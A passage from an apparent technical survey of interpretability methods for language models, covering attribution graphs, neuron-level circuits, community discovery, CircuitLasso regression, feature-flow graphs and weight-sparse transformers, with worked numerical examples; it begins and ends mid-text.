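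They also checked the graphs against interventions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Many layers later, the local model's predictions were much worse, especially for the size of the effect. Most tests of individual graphs were fairly lenient, since they changed whole groups of features, looked mainly at the direction of the effect and used the range of layers where that effect was largest.

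Frozen attention is a more basic limitation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph contains an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because the word before it was also "Aunt". The graphs also contain only active features, so they can't explain an answer that depends on the model suppressing a feature.

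Each graph covers one output on one prompt. The weights between transcoder features are the same for every prompt, but many of the largest connect features that are never active together and so have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues filtered these out by giving more weight to pairs that are often active together. This made the connections easier to interpret, but it also promoted some pairs with almost no direct connection, and the method tends to miss features that suppress each other.

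According to Knowledge Atlas, a third-party collection of research notes, only about 25% of prompts yielded an insight the researchers found satisfying. That figure is secondhand and subjective, but if it is roughly right, the published examples come from the minority of cases where the method worked well.

Other researchers can now make such graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library from Anthropic. Two of the company's research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed it. The library computes attribution graphs for models that already have trained transcoders, displays the graphs in a browser and lets users test them by changing features. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library and its integration with Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore features and graphs without running the code.

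## Circuits built from individual neurons

Researchers have to train sparse autoencoders and transcoders for each model they study, and the resulting features never reproduce the model exactly. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. Most circuit researchers had still avoided them, because few neurons seemed to have a function that could be described and circuits made of neurons were enormous. Several studies from 2026 dispute both points.

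### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each neuron in GPT-2 XL and checked how well the explanations matched the neurons' behaviour. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the explanations matched well for more than 1,000 neurons, with a correlation of at least 0.8, but failed for the vast majority. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the project managed to interpret 1.7% of them.

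Neuron circuits were also discouragingly large. In the agreement test of Marks and colleagues, they needed many times more nodes than circuits of sparse features. But the "neurons" in that test were coordinates of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. Arora and colleagues argue that these are the wrong activations to study, and they measured the activations inside the MLP block instead.

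### Inside the MLP block

Many recent models, including Llama, use a gated MLP block. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) writes it as

MLP(h) = W_down (σ(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

where h is the vector that the block reads, σ is the SiLU function (also called Swish), and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Neuron i has one row in W_gate, one row in W_up and one column in W_down. The two rows determine its activation, and the block adds that activation times the column to the residual stream.

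For example, suppose a neuron's gate row gives 3 and its up row gives 2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is 2.86 × 2, or about 5.7. If the up row gives −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. Some researchers therefore give separate descriptions of a neuron's positive and negative activations, which are its two poles.

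A circuit can be smaller when its nodes are neurons rather than MLP output coordinates, even though there are more neurons to choose from. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, while the output of its MLP block has only 4,096 coordinates. Suppose a single neuron carries the information that the subject is plural. Its column in W_down generally has nonzero entries at all 4,096 positions, so every output coordinate receives a little of the signal. Preserving the signal therefore takes one node in a circuit of neurons, but a large share of the coordinates in a circuit of output coordinates.

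The neurons form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with individual coordinates. It does so because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. For example, the simpler function ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on which axes we use. No such function acts on the output of the MLP block, which the model adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that this is why activations work better than outputs.

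### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

Arora and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the four agreement tasks of Marks and colleagues. For each task, they scored the nodes on 300 pairs of clean and counterfactual prompts and kept the k nodes with the highest scores as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs, replacing every node outside it with that node's average activation. They did this separately for neurons, for coordinates of the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream, and for SAE features at the same three locations.

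The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a published collection, and had eight times as many features as the activations have dimensions. A circuit of features could also include error nodes, which gives the SAEs an advantage.

When scored with integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model constant in the backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, which made neuron circuits comparable to SAE circuits. RelP improved the results for MLP-output SAEs only slightly and did not improve those for residual-stream SAEs.

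Additional runs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported the same conclusion. So did a version of the test without counterfactual prompts in the scoring step, where the score measures the effect of reducing an activation to zero:

score = activation · gradient of the logit difference

This version matters because many interesting behaviours have no obvious minimal pair. The sentences still came from the agreement templates, however.

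The 200 neurons are also only part of the mechanism that performs agreement. Every node in these circuits is an MLP neuron, so the test ablates only neurons and leaves the attention heads running. In "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to carry the grammatical number of "athlete" to the end of the clause, and only attention can move information between positions. The comparison with MLP-output SAEs is fair in this respect, because those circuits leave attention running too.

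The templates are a more serious limit, because all prompts in a task have the same structure and the model only has to choose between two forms of a verb. A behaviour that depends on a wider range of words or facts may need many more neurons, and the advantage over SAEs might disappear.

### Connecting the neurons

To find edges, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gives up to 500,000 possible edges per prompt. They scored each edge by how much of the output it accounts for:

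flow from s to t = (contribution of s to t's activation ÷ t's activation) × t's own score

Suppose neuron t has an activation of 2.0, s contributes 0.5 of that, and t's score is 0.6. The flow is then 0.5 ÷ 2.0 × 0.6 = 0.15.

They compared integrated gradients with two versions of RelP. One version measures the total effect of s on t, including any effect through MLP neurons in between. The other blocks those routes and measures only the direct effect. The direct version worked best, probably because the total version counts an effect twice when it passes through a neuron that has edges of its own.

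With direct effects, a circuit with about 10% of the candidate edges was more than 80% faithful and remained close to complete. Arora and colleagues give this as roughly 100,000 edges, although 10% of the 500,000 candidates would be 50,000. Either way, the circuit has far too many edges for a person to read.

A circuit can have too many neurons for a person to follow, even before counting the connections between them. A trace of how the instruction-tuned Llama answers one question about a state capital found 257 neurons, from which 23 with meaningful descriptions were picked out by hand. A reader of the smaller circuit has to trust that the other 234 neurons don't change the explanation.

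### Descriptions and groups

The descriptions in that example came from an automated system. A language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and a second model tried to predict the neuron's activations from each candidate. The system kept the description that gave the best predictions. This helps with single neurons, but a person still has to notice that several of them do the same job.

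ADAG (*Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs*, 2026), a follow-up by the same four researchers, automates the whole process. It traces a circuit, clusters its neurons, and describes them in ordinary language. Arora and colleagues say it largely solves the problems of size and description, as well as some inefficiency in their earlier code. However, a label can fit a group of neurons well on average and still be wrong for some of them, so researchers still need to test the group with interventions.

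### Finding groups without choosing a task

Researchers normally start a circuit search by choosing a task. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) start with ordinary text instead. They look for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly matter together, then investigate what the groups do.

They used ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical texts. They also added about half a million prompts aimed at behaviours already known to depend on few neurons. The search has three steps:

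1. **Score the neurons.** For each prompt, multiply every neuron's activation at the last token by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction, and take the absolute value. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
2. **Link neurons that occur together.** Count how many prompts selected both neurons of a pair, and compare the count with what one would expect by chance.
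3. **Find communities.** Apply the Leiden algorithm, which divides a network into groups with strong links inside them.

The comparison with chance matters because two neurons that are each selected often will often be selected together even if they are unrelated. Suppose that one neuron was selected on 10,000 of the ten million prompts and another on 5,000. If they were unrelated, they would be selected together on about 10,000 × 5,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 5 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. If they are actually selected together on 50 prompts, the count is about 20 standard deviations above chance. This z-score becomes the weight of the link. Shilov and colleagues kept links with a z-score of at least 8 and at least five shared prompts.

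The Leiden algorithm has a setting, γ, and higher values give smaller, tighter groups. In the version used here, a group's score is the total weight of its internal links minus γ for every pair of neurons in it. With γ = 32, two groups merge if the average link weight between them is above 32. No single value suits every mechanism, so the researchers ran the algorithm with six values from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons and removed 17 "always on" neurons, each selected on more than a fifth of all prompts.

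### Three causal tests

Neurons can matter on the same prompts without working together. Shilov and colleagues therefore tested the communities on about nine million new prompts. For each community and prompt, they chose some of the layers the community spans, set neurons in those layers to zero at the last token, and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
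|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

If the model was originally certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 means it has fallen to about 82%. The layer test is needed because any group would look sufficient in a layer that doesn't affect the prediction.

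One community that passed has nine neurons in nine layers and chooses between "is" and "are" after "there". Given "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", the model predicts "are" with near certainty. When the nine neurons are set to zero, it predicts "is" with 65% probability. Another community copies names from earlier in the text. Removing one of its neurons raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, whereas a community that handles words after "an" kept working when any single neuron was removed.

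### What the coverage figure means

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7% when the same community had to pass in four or more layers, and to 3.3% when it had to pass in twelve or more. Communities with no more than 16 neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

To see how much of this could be chance, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping the groups' sizes and layers the same. In a separate run with one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered 2.9% of prompts and the real ones 9.9%. The baseline is probably this high because a prompt can pass with any of thousands of groups and any choice of layers. The 2.9% figure applies only to coverage of at least one layer. Shuffled groups should cover fewer prompts when four or twelve layers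 are required at once, but this is a guess without baselines for those cases.

Shilov and colleagues use "explained" in a narrow sense to describe a covered prompt. In the least demanding case, a few neurons can stand in for the rest of the MLP block in one of 32 layers, while all the other layers and attention heads run normally. The prediction may depend on much that the community doesn't explain, so the results don't show that the method explains a tenth of what the model does.

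The tests also don't show what a community does. To find out, Shilov and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, up to 100 prompts per community, along with the predictions before and after ablation. The model sorted 5,281 communities into broad classes. Common phrases accounted for 42.3% of the communities and 31.3% of the prompts they covered. Grammar accounted for only 2.9% of communities but 15.3% of prompts, because a few grammatical choices come up very often. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and copying, covered only 2.9%. Individual labels may be wrong, but the method clearly finds mostly local choices of words and formatting.

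Limits of the search may explain some of the missing 90%. It looks only at the last token, so it can't find a mechanism in which neurons at earlier positions prepare information for later ones. It also assigns each neuron to only one community at each value of γ, even if the neuron has several roles. Coverage also depends heavily on which neurons are selected at the start. When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by activation strength alone, without gradients, coverage fell to 2.7%, slightly below that of the shuffled groups.

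### Goodfire's case for neurons

Shilov and most of his colleagues work at Goodfire, a startup whose researchers have argued more broadly for studying individual neurons. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. He had earlier started the OpenAI project that could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones, while 2–4% remained unexplained.

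Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related things as it develops during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things. If Cammarata is right, a neuron's meanings share a history and one can study the neuron as it is, whereas if superposition is the cause, they are an arbitrary mixture that one has to separate before studying the network's circuits.

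*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The paper then groups each neuron's strong activations by their role in circuits, based on which earlier neurons cause them and which later neurons use them. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

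They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The agents could also write new text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

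### Neurons or learned features

The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the figures of 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable. The newer audit used a different model and better tools. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and found that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. So the model's age explains only part of the change. Having one main meaning is also an easier standard to meet than having an explanation that accurately predicts the activations.

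The dispute centres on how strict the standard for a single meaning should be. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines it too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata concedes that his percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many of the weaker activations one includes. Nanda also doubts that neuron descriptions can ever guarantee a complete picture. The ablation result of Tigges and colleagues shows that weak activations matter little on average, but they could still matter a great deal on a few important prompts.

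*DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into narrower subunits, gives examples of neurons that are hard to capture in a single description. In Gemma 3 270M, one neuron responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and another to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. These are only a few neurons from a very small model, and Cammarata expects smaller models to have broader neurons, but the examples show why someone might prefer to split a neuron before putting it in a circuit.

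Looking at what neurons output, as well as what activates them, removes some of the disagreement. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that helps the model produce "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This suggests that many neurons with puzzling inputs can still have a clear role in a particular circuit.

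The argument for learned features holds even if neurons are useful. According to Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, superposition lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. A sparse dictionary can in principle recover each of these features, which a fixed set of neurons cannot. In practice, dictionaries suffer from reconstruction errors, feature splitting and feature absorption. A neuron circuit avoids those problems, but a person may have to describe the same neuron differently for each task.

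Trained tools still have an advantage in some uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. For circuits, the evidence that neurons can match learned features comes mainly from comparisons with SAEs. Arora and colleagues note that Ameisen and colleagues never ran their tracing algorithm with neurons in place of cross-layer transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues compared the transcoders only with neurons selected by an activation threshold, and the community experiments suggest that activation alone is a poor guide to which neurons matter.

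## Estimating circuits by sparse regression on recorded activations

The methods described so far score a connection by changing an activation or computing a gradient. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which instead records activations while the model processes a set of prompts, then uses regression to predict later components from earlier ones. If an earlier component helps to predict a later one, the method adds an edge between them to the circuit. This takes only forward passes, which is attractive for sparse features because they have so many possible edges. However, one component can predict another without affecting it.

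### The regression

CircuitLasso approximates the activation of component j as a weighted sum of the other components' activations:

x(j) ≈ A(1,j) · x(1) + A(2,j) · x(2) + …

If the coefficient A(i,j) isn't zero, the circuit has an edge from i to j. Let X be a table of recorded activations, with one row for each component and one column for each prompt. The method chooses the coefficients that minimise

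‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ · (sum of all |A(i,j)|), subject to the graph of A having no cycles

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which makes this regression a lasso. Ordinary regression would give almost every pair of components a nonzero coefficient, whereas the lasso sets many coefficients to exactly 0.

For example, suppose there is only one predictor, scaled so that its average square is 1, and the best coefficient without a penalty is 0.8. With λ = 0.4, the lasso minimises (b − 0.8)² + 0.4 · |b|, which gives b = 0.6. If the best coefficient without a penalty were 0.15, the lasso would give 0, because any other value would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error.

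### Why the order of computation helps

Without the rule against cycles, the regression would be useless, since every component could predict itself perfectly. But the rule is hard to enforce when nobody knows which variables come first, because even ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ different graphs without cycles.

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, found a way to express the rule as a smooth constraint. If M is a matrix of non-negative edge weights, a diagonal entry of Mᵏ is above 0 exactly when some route of k edges leads from that variable back to itself. One can therefore add up all the powers,

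I + M + M²/2! + M³/3! + …

and require every diagonal entry of the sum to equal 1. Gradient descent can work with this constraint. However, *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (2019) points out that it makes the problem non-convex, so the search can settle on a poor solution.

A transformer computes its components in a known order. CircuitLasso sorts the components by that order and fixes A(i,j) at 0 unless i comes before j. Every edge then points forwards, so no cycle can form. With three components, the method predicts the second from the first and the third from the first two. Shojaie and Michailidis (2009), in *Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs*, had already used a known order to split the problem into separate lasso regressions, one for each variable. Each regression is convex, so it has no poor local minima, where training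 a learned mask can get stuck. The order also gives the direction of every edge, which you often can't infer from recorded data alone.

This doesn't guarantee that the edges are right. Shojaie and Michailidis proved that the plain lasso recovers the true graph only under strict conditions. Milder conditions are enough for a variant that puts a smaller penalty on coefficients that were large in a first fit, but CircuitLasso uses the plain lasso. Both results also assume that the data come from a linear system with independent noise. A transformer is nonlinear and has no such noise, and Yin and colleagues don't claim these guarantees for their method.

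### Cost compared with EAP-IG

Both CircuitLasso and EAP-IG need a forward pass on each prompt to record the activations. After that, Yin and colleagues estimate the additional cost for short prompts as roughly

CircuitLasso: M · L · (L − 1) · d² / (2√ε)

EAP-IG: 12 · M · S · n · d² · (2 + f)

Here M is the number of prompts, L the number of recorded locations, d the number of coordinates at each location, S the number of layers, n the number of tokens per prompt, f the expansion factor of the MLP block, and ε how close the regression must come to its optimum.

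The number of tokens appears only in the second formula because CircuitLasso averages each activation over all the tokens in a prompt before fitting. Its advantage is therefore largest on long prompts with few recorded locations. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, recording the attention and MLP outputs of every layer gives 24 locations. With f = 4 and ε = 0.0001, CircuitLasso then takes less compute than EAP-IG for prompts of more than about 32 tokens. This is only a rough guide, since the formulas leave out constants that depend on the data. They also count only one gradient step for EAP-IG. With the usual five, the threshold would drop to about 6 tokens.

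For sparse features, the number of parameters in the regression grows with the square of the dictionary size, because it needs one for every possible edge. Yin and colleagues object to learned masks for this reason, and the objection applies equally to the regression. However, the regression can fit its parameters without running the model again.

### Accuracy on circuits with known edges

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 cases from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to contain known circuits. Sixteen are synthetic tasks and one is indirect object identification (IOI). They measured accuracy by structural Hamming distance (SHD), the total number of missing and wrongly added edges.

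The last two columns of the table cover only the 16 synthetic cases. The last row shows the scores of a method that always returns an empty graph.

| Method | Mean SHD, 17 cases | Mean time | Missed edges per case | Wrong edges per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 1.90 | 0.44 |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 1.65 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 2.23 | 0.85 |
| Empty graph | – | – | 3.31 | 0 |

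CircuitLasso was three times as fast as EAP-IG and nearly as accurate. A nonlinear version reached a mean SHD of 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one, which made it slower than EAP-IG.

CircuitLasso does about as well as EAP-IG on this benchmark, but neither does well. The 16 synthetic circuits have an average of only 3.3 edges, and nine of them have just two. CircuitLasso's SHD on these circuits averages about 2.3, only one edge better than predicting no edges at all. Missed edges made up 81% of its errors. It found 40% of the true edges in an average case, compared with 49% for EAP-IG, and it found none in four cases, compared with one for EAP-IG. On the larger IOI circuit, the averages imply that CircuitLasso and EAP-IG each had an SHD of about 16, while EAP had 12.

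Regression can miss an edge even with unlimited data. Suppose A and B are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a later component computes A × B. Changing either one flips the sign of the product, but neither is correlated with the product, so both coefficients are 0. Gated MLP blocks multiply two values in this way, although their values are rarely so evenly balanced. Yin and colleagues argue that a real dependency will generally produce some linear correlation.

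### Grammar features in GPT-2 small

Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to SAE features in GPT-2 small. They used 8,551 sentences from the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, in which linguists have marked each sentence as grammatical or not. They encoded the output activations of each of the 12 layers with an SAE of 32,768 features. They then predicted each layer's features from those of the layer before, and the grammaticality label from the features of the last layer.

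To name a feature, they collected the words that activated it most and then changed those words. One feature in the last layer had an activation of 1.35 on "himself" in "He said that himself was hungry", and 0 when they replaced "himself" with "him". They labelled it "-self". Working backwards from such features, they found three patterns:

- Some concepts persist. A path of "-self" features runs from layer 8 to layer 12.
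- Some features merge concepts. One feature in layer 9 combines the concepts of two features in layer 8.
- Some features drop part of a concept. A feature in layer 11 responds only to "himself", while its parent in layer 10 responds to other "-self" words too.

Yin and colleagues chose the paths in their diagram because they were easy to interpret, so the diagram doesn't show how common these patterns are.

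Other edges are harder to believe, such as one from a hunger feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call it spurious and suspect that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. In the sentence about "himself", the edge can't be real, because "hungry" comes later and GPT-2 computes the activations at each word without access to later words. CircuitLasso can't rule out the edge on these grounds because averaging over tokens removes the word order.

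They also found an edge from hunger to eating, which they describe as capturing cause and effect, and one from eating to hunger, which they describe as running the wrong way. But whether hunger makes people eat is irrelevant to whether one feature affects another inside GPT-2, so either edge could be real or spurious.

The link to grammaticality is weak as well. With the best λ, the regression predicted the label for 72.8% of test sentences, compared with 69.1% under a much stronger penalty that left almost no features in use. The labels came from linguists, so the regression explains a classifier fitted to GPT-2's features, not a judgement GPT-2 itself makes.

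Yin and colleagues ablated features in the model and found that their circuits were about as faithful and complete as those from Marks and colleagues' SHIFT method. For this comparison, they ran SHIFT without error nodes, attention features or MLP features, and evaluated both methods on the training sentences. They tested individual edges, however, by setting coefficients to zero in the regression. This shows which edges matter to the regression's predictions, but not whether the same connections exist in GPT-2.

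### Faster debiasing at a single layer

CircuitLasso's speed advantage was largest on Bias in Bios, where the task is to classify professions without relying on gender. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and SHIFT took 908, not counting the time people spent inspecting features. People also had fewer features to inspect with CircuitLasso, 59 instead of 71.

After a person removed the gender-related features and the classifier was retrained on the rest, profession accuracy was 96.9% with CircuitLasso and 96.0% with SHIFT. An ordinary sparse classifier on the same kind of features reached 95.0%, so the methods are hard to tell apart on this task.

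In this experiment, CircuitLasso only ranked the features at a single layer by how well they predicted the profession. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this is equivalent to training a sparse linear classifier, and they don't present it as a test of multilayer circuits. Much of the time saved therefore comes from doing a simpler task. The experiment shows that CircuitLasso can find gender-related features quickly, but it doesn't test whether the edges between layers are correct.

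### When prediction and influence come apart

The hunger edge is an example of confounding, where a third factor drives two variables and makes them look connected. Suppose a component U is 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. Two later components read it:

A = 2U

B = 3U

A comes before B, but B doesn't take A as input. The recorded data doesn't include U, and B is always exactly 1.5 times A in that data, so regression without a penalty gives an edge from A to B with a coefficient of 1.5. If A is patched from 2 to −2 on a prompt where U is 1, the regression predicts that B will fall from 3 to −3, but B stays at 3 in the model.

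The L1 penalty doesn't help much. With λ = 0.4 and the error averaged over prompts, it reduces the coefficient from 1.5 to 1.45, and removing the edge would take a λ of 12. More prompts don't help either. Recording U isn't enough, because A and U always vary together, so the data can't show which of them affects B. One would need prompts on which A and U vary separately, or an intervention that changes one without the other.

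Confounding should be common in language models, because the components all process the same text and the residual stream lets information bypass any component. SAEs add another source of confounding, since the part of the activation they fail to reconstruct can affect later features but isn't included in the regression.

Yin and colleagues reply that they are trying to find a "dependency skeleton", a map of the strongest dependencies among the recorded components, rather than measure causal effects, and they warn against reading the coefficients as effect sizes. They add that the penalty filters out weak dependencies, whether these come from small effects or from missing components. This is a fair defence of the coefficients, but it doesn't fully answer the example above, where the dependency is strong and the edge itself is wrong. They also describe the skeleton as showing which components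 influence which others, which is a causal claim.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that the problem can arise even when all the relevant components are recorded. In one example, two recorded numbers are always equal and the output is a copy of the second. Regressing the output on the first gives a coefficient of 1, yet changing only the first has no effect on the output. More generally, data recorded on ordinary prompts show how the output responds to the combinations of activations that occur on those prompts. An intervention can create a combination that never occurs on them, and the recorded data alone don't determine the output in that case.

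Guo and colleagues also compared predictions with the results of ablating single SAE features in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. When an ablation changed the output, a gradient predicted the right direction 91–97% of the time, depending on the model. A regression on the feature's score at the last token did so only 17–35% of the time. This comparison is harsher than it would be for CircuitLasso, because many of the features never fire at the last token. For those features the regression predicted no change, which they counted as wrong. Regressions on averages over tokens avoided most of this problem but still tended to overstate the effects. The study also used one feature at a time and measured effects on the output, so it doesn't directly test edges between features.

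A sensible use of CircuitLasso would be to propose edges with little compute and then patch the ones that matter. Patching those edges wouldn't recover the ones CircuitLasso misses, which were the larger problem on InterpBench. It is also unclear how the method compares with learned masks, because Yin and colleagues left that experiment to future work. They concede that masks offer guarantees that regression doesn't, because masks optimise faithfulness directly.

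### Graphs from dictionary weights alone

Some feature graphs can be built without recorded activations. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) connect features whose directions in the SAE dictionaries have high cosine similarity. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer, they find the most similar features, one each from the residual stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output.

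If only the earlier stream contains a close match, the layer probably passed the feature on unchanged. If the MLP or attention output also contains one, the layer probably processed an existing feature. If the match is only in the MLP or attention output, the feature is probably new. The method can't explain features that have no close match anywhere. Repeating the comparison layer by layer gives a graph of how a feature develops through the model.

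Laptev and colleagues checked the links in Gemma 2 2B by removing a feature's predecessor and seeing whether the feature switched off. It did so much more often when they removed the closest match than when they removed a random one of the five closest. Weakening linked features across several layers also suppressed topics in generated text more effectively than changing only the starting features. The similarities therefore carry some information about cause and effect. The method doesn't use sentences, so it can't link hunger to "-self" merely because the two appear together.

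Cosine similarity can miss connections between features, because a feature can affect another that points in a quite different direction. For example, if a target feature points along the sum of three perpendicular features, its cosine similarity with each of them is only 0.58. An MLP block can also map one direction to an unrelated one.

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured how often this happens between two layers of Pythia-160M. They looked for cases in which a feature already in the residual stream and a feature in the MLP output jointly predicted a target feature in the next layer. They removed the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88.0% of the 38,125 strong cases, both features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the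 target, so a search for close matches would have missed them. With a cutoff of 0.4, the search would still have missed 62.1%.

The share was lower in Gemma-3-4B, at 53.6% with the 0.7 cutoff, though Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates there. They ranked candidates by how much the two features together predicted beyond what each predicted alone, which may favour cases that pairwise similarity misses. Close matches were fairly reliable. In Pythia, 70% of the candidates whose MLP feature had a similarity of at least 0.7 with the target showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all candidates.

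## Training models so that their circuits are small

All the methods so far search for circuits in already trained models. Another approach is to train the model so that its components have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by holding most of a transformer's weights at zero. Each neuron in such a model reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many coordinates. However, these models need far more compute than ordinary ones of similar ability.

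### Keeping most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained models with a design close to GPT-2's on Python code. Each training step has two parts:

1. Update all the weights by gradient descent, as usual.
2. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed share of the weights, those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to 0.

For example, if a row of four weights is 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 and the model may keep only one in four, the row becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and 0. The zeroed weights still receive gradients, so one can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. Training starts with all weights in use and gradually lowers the share that can be nonzero, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. In most parts of the network, the models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations.

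One part of the model stays dense, a table of which token tends to follow which. This table feeds directly into the logits, so the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

### Measuring the circuits

The graph here is finer than in most earlier work. A node is a neuron, an attention channel (one coordinate of a head's queries, keys or values), or a residual channel (a point where a block reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream). An edge is a single nonzero weight. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

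Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, a variable name should be followed by ".add" if the variable is a set and by "+=" if it is a string. For each task, they trained a mask over the nodes, with a penalty for every node kept, and replaced the removed nodes' activations with their averages over the training data. They looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the right token.

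They preferred average activations to activations from a counterfactual prompt. In the set-or-string task, for example, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

When a sparse model and a dense model with the same pretraining loss were pruned, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges at any given task loss, averaged over the tasks. Removing these circuits from the full sparse model severely damaged its performance. However, the comparison counts the dense model's own neurons and weights, so it doesn't show that sparse models have smaller circuits than one could find in a dense model using learned features.

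### A complete circuit for closing a string

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. After `print("hello`, for example, it should predict `")` and not `')`. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in four steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block, 863 and 2790, read the embedding of the opening token from residual channels 205 and 207. One neuron detects double quotes and the other single quotes.
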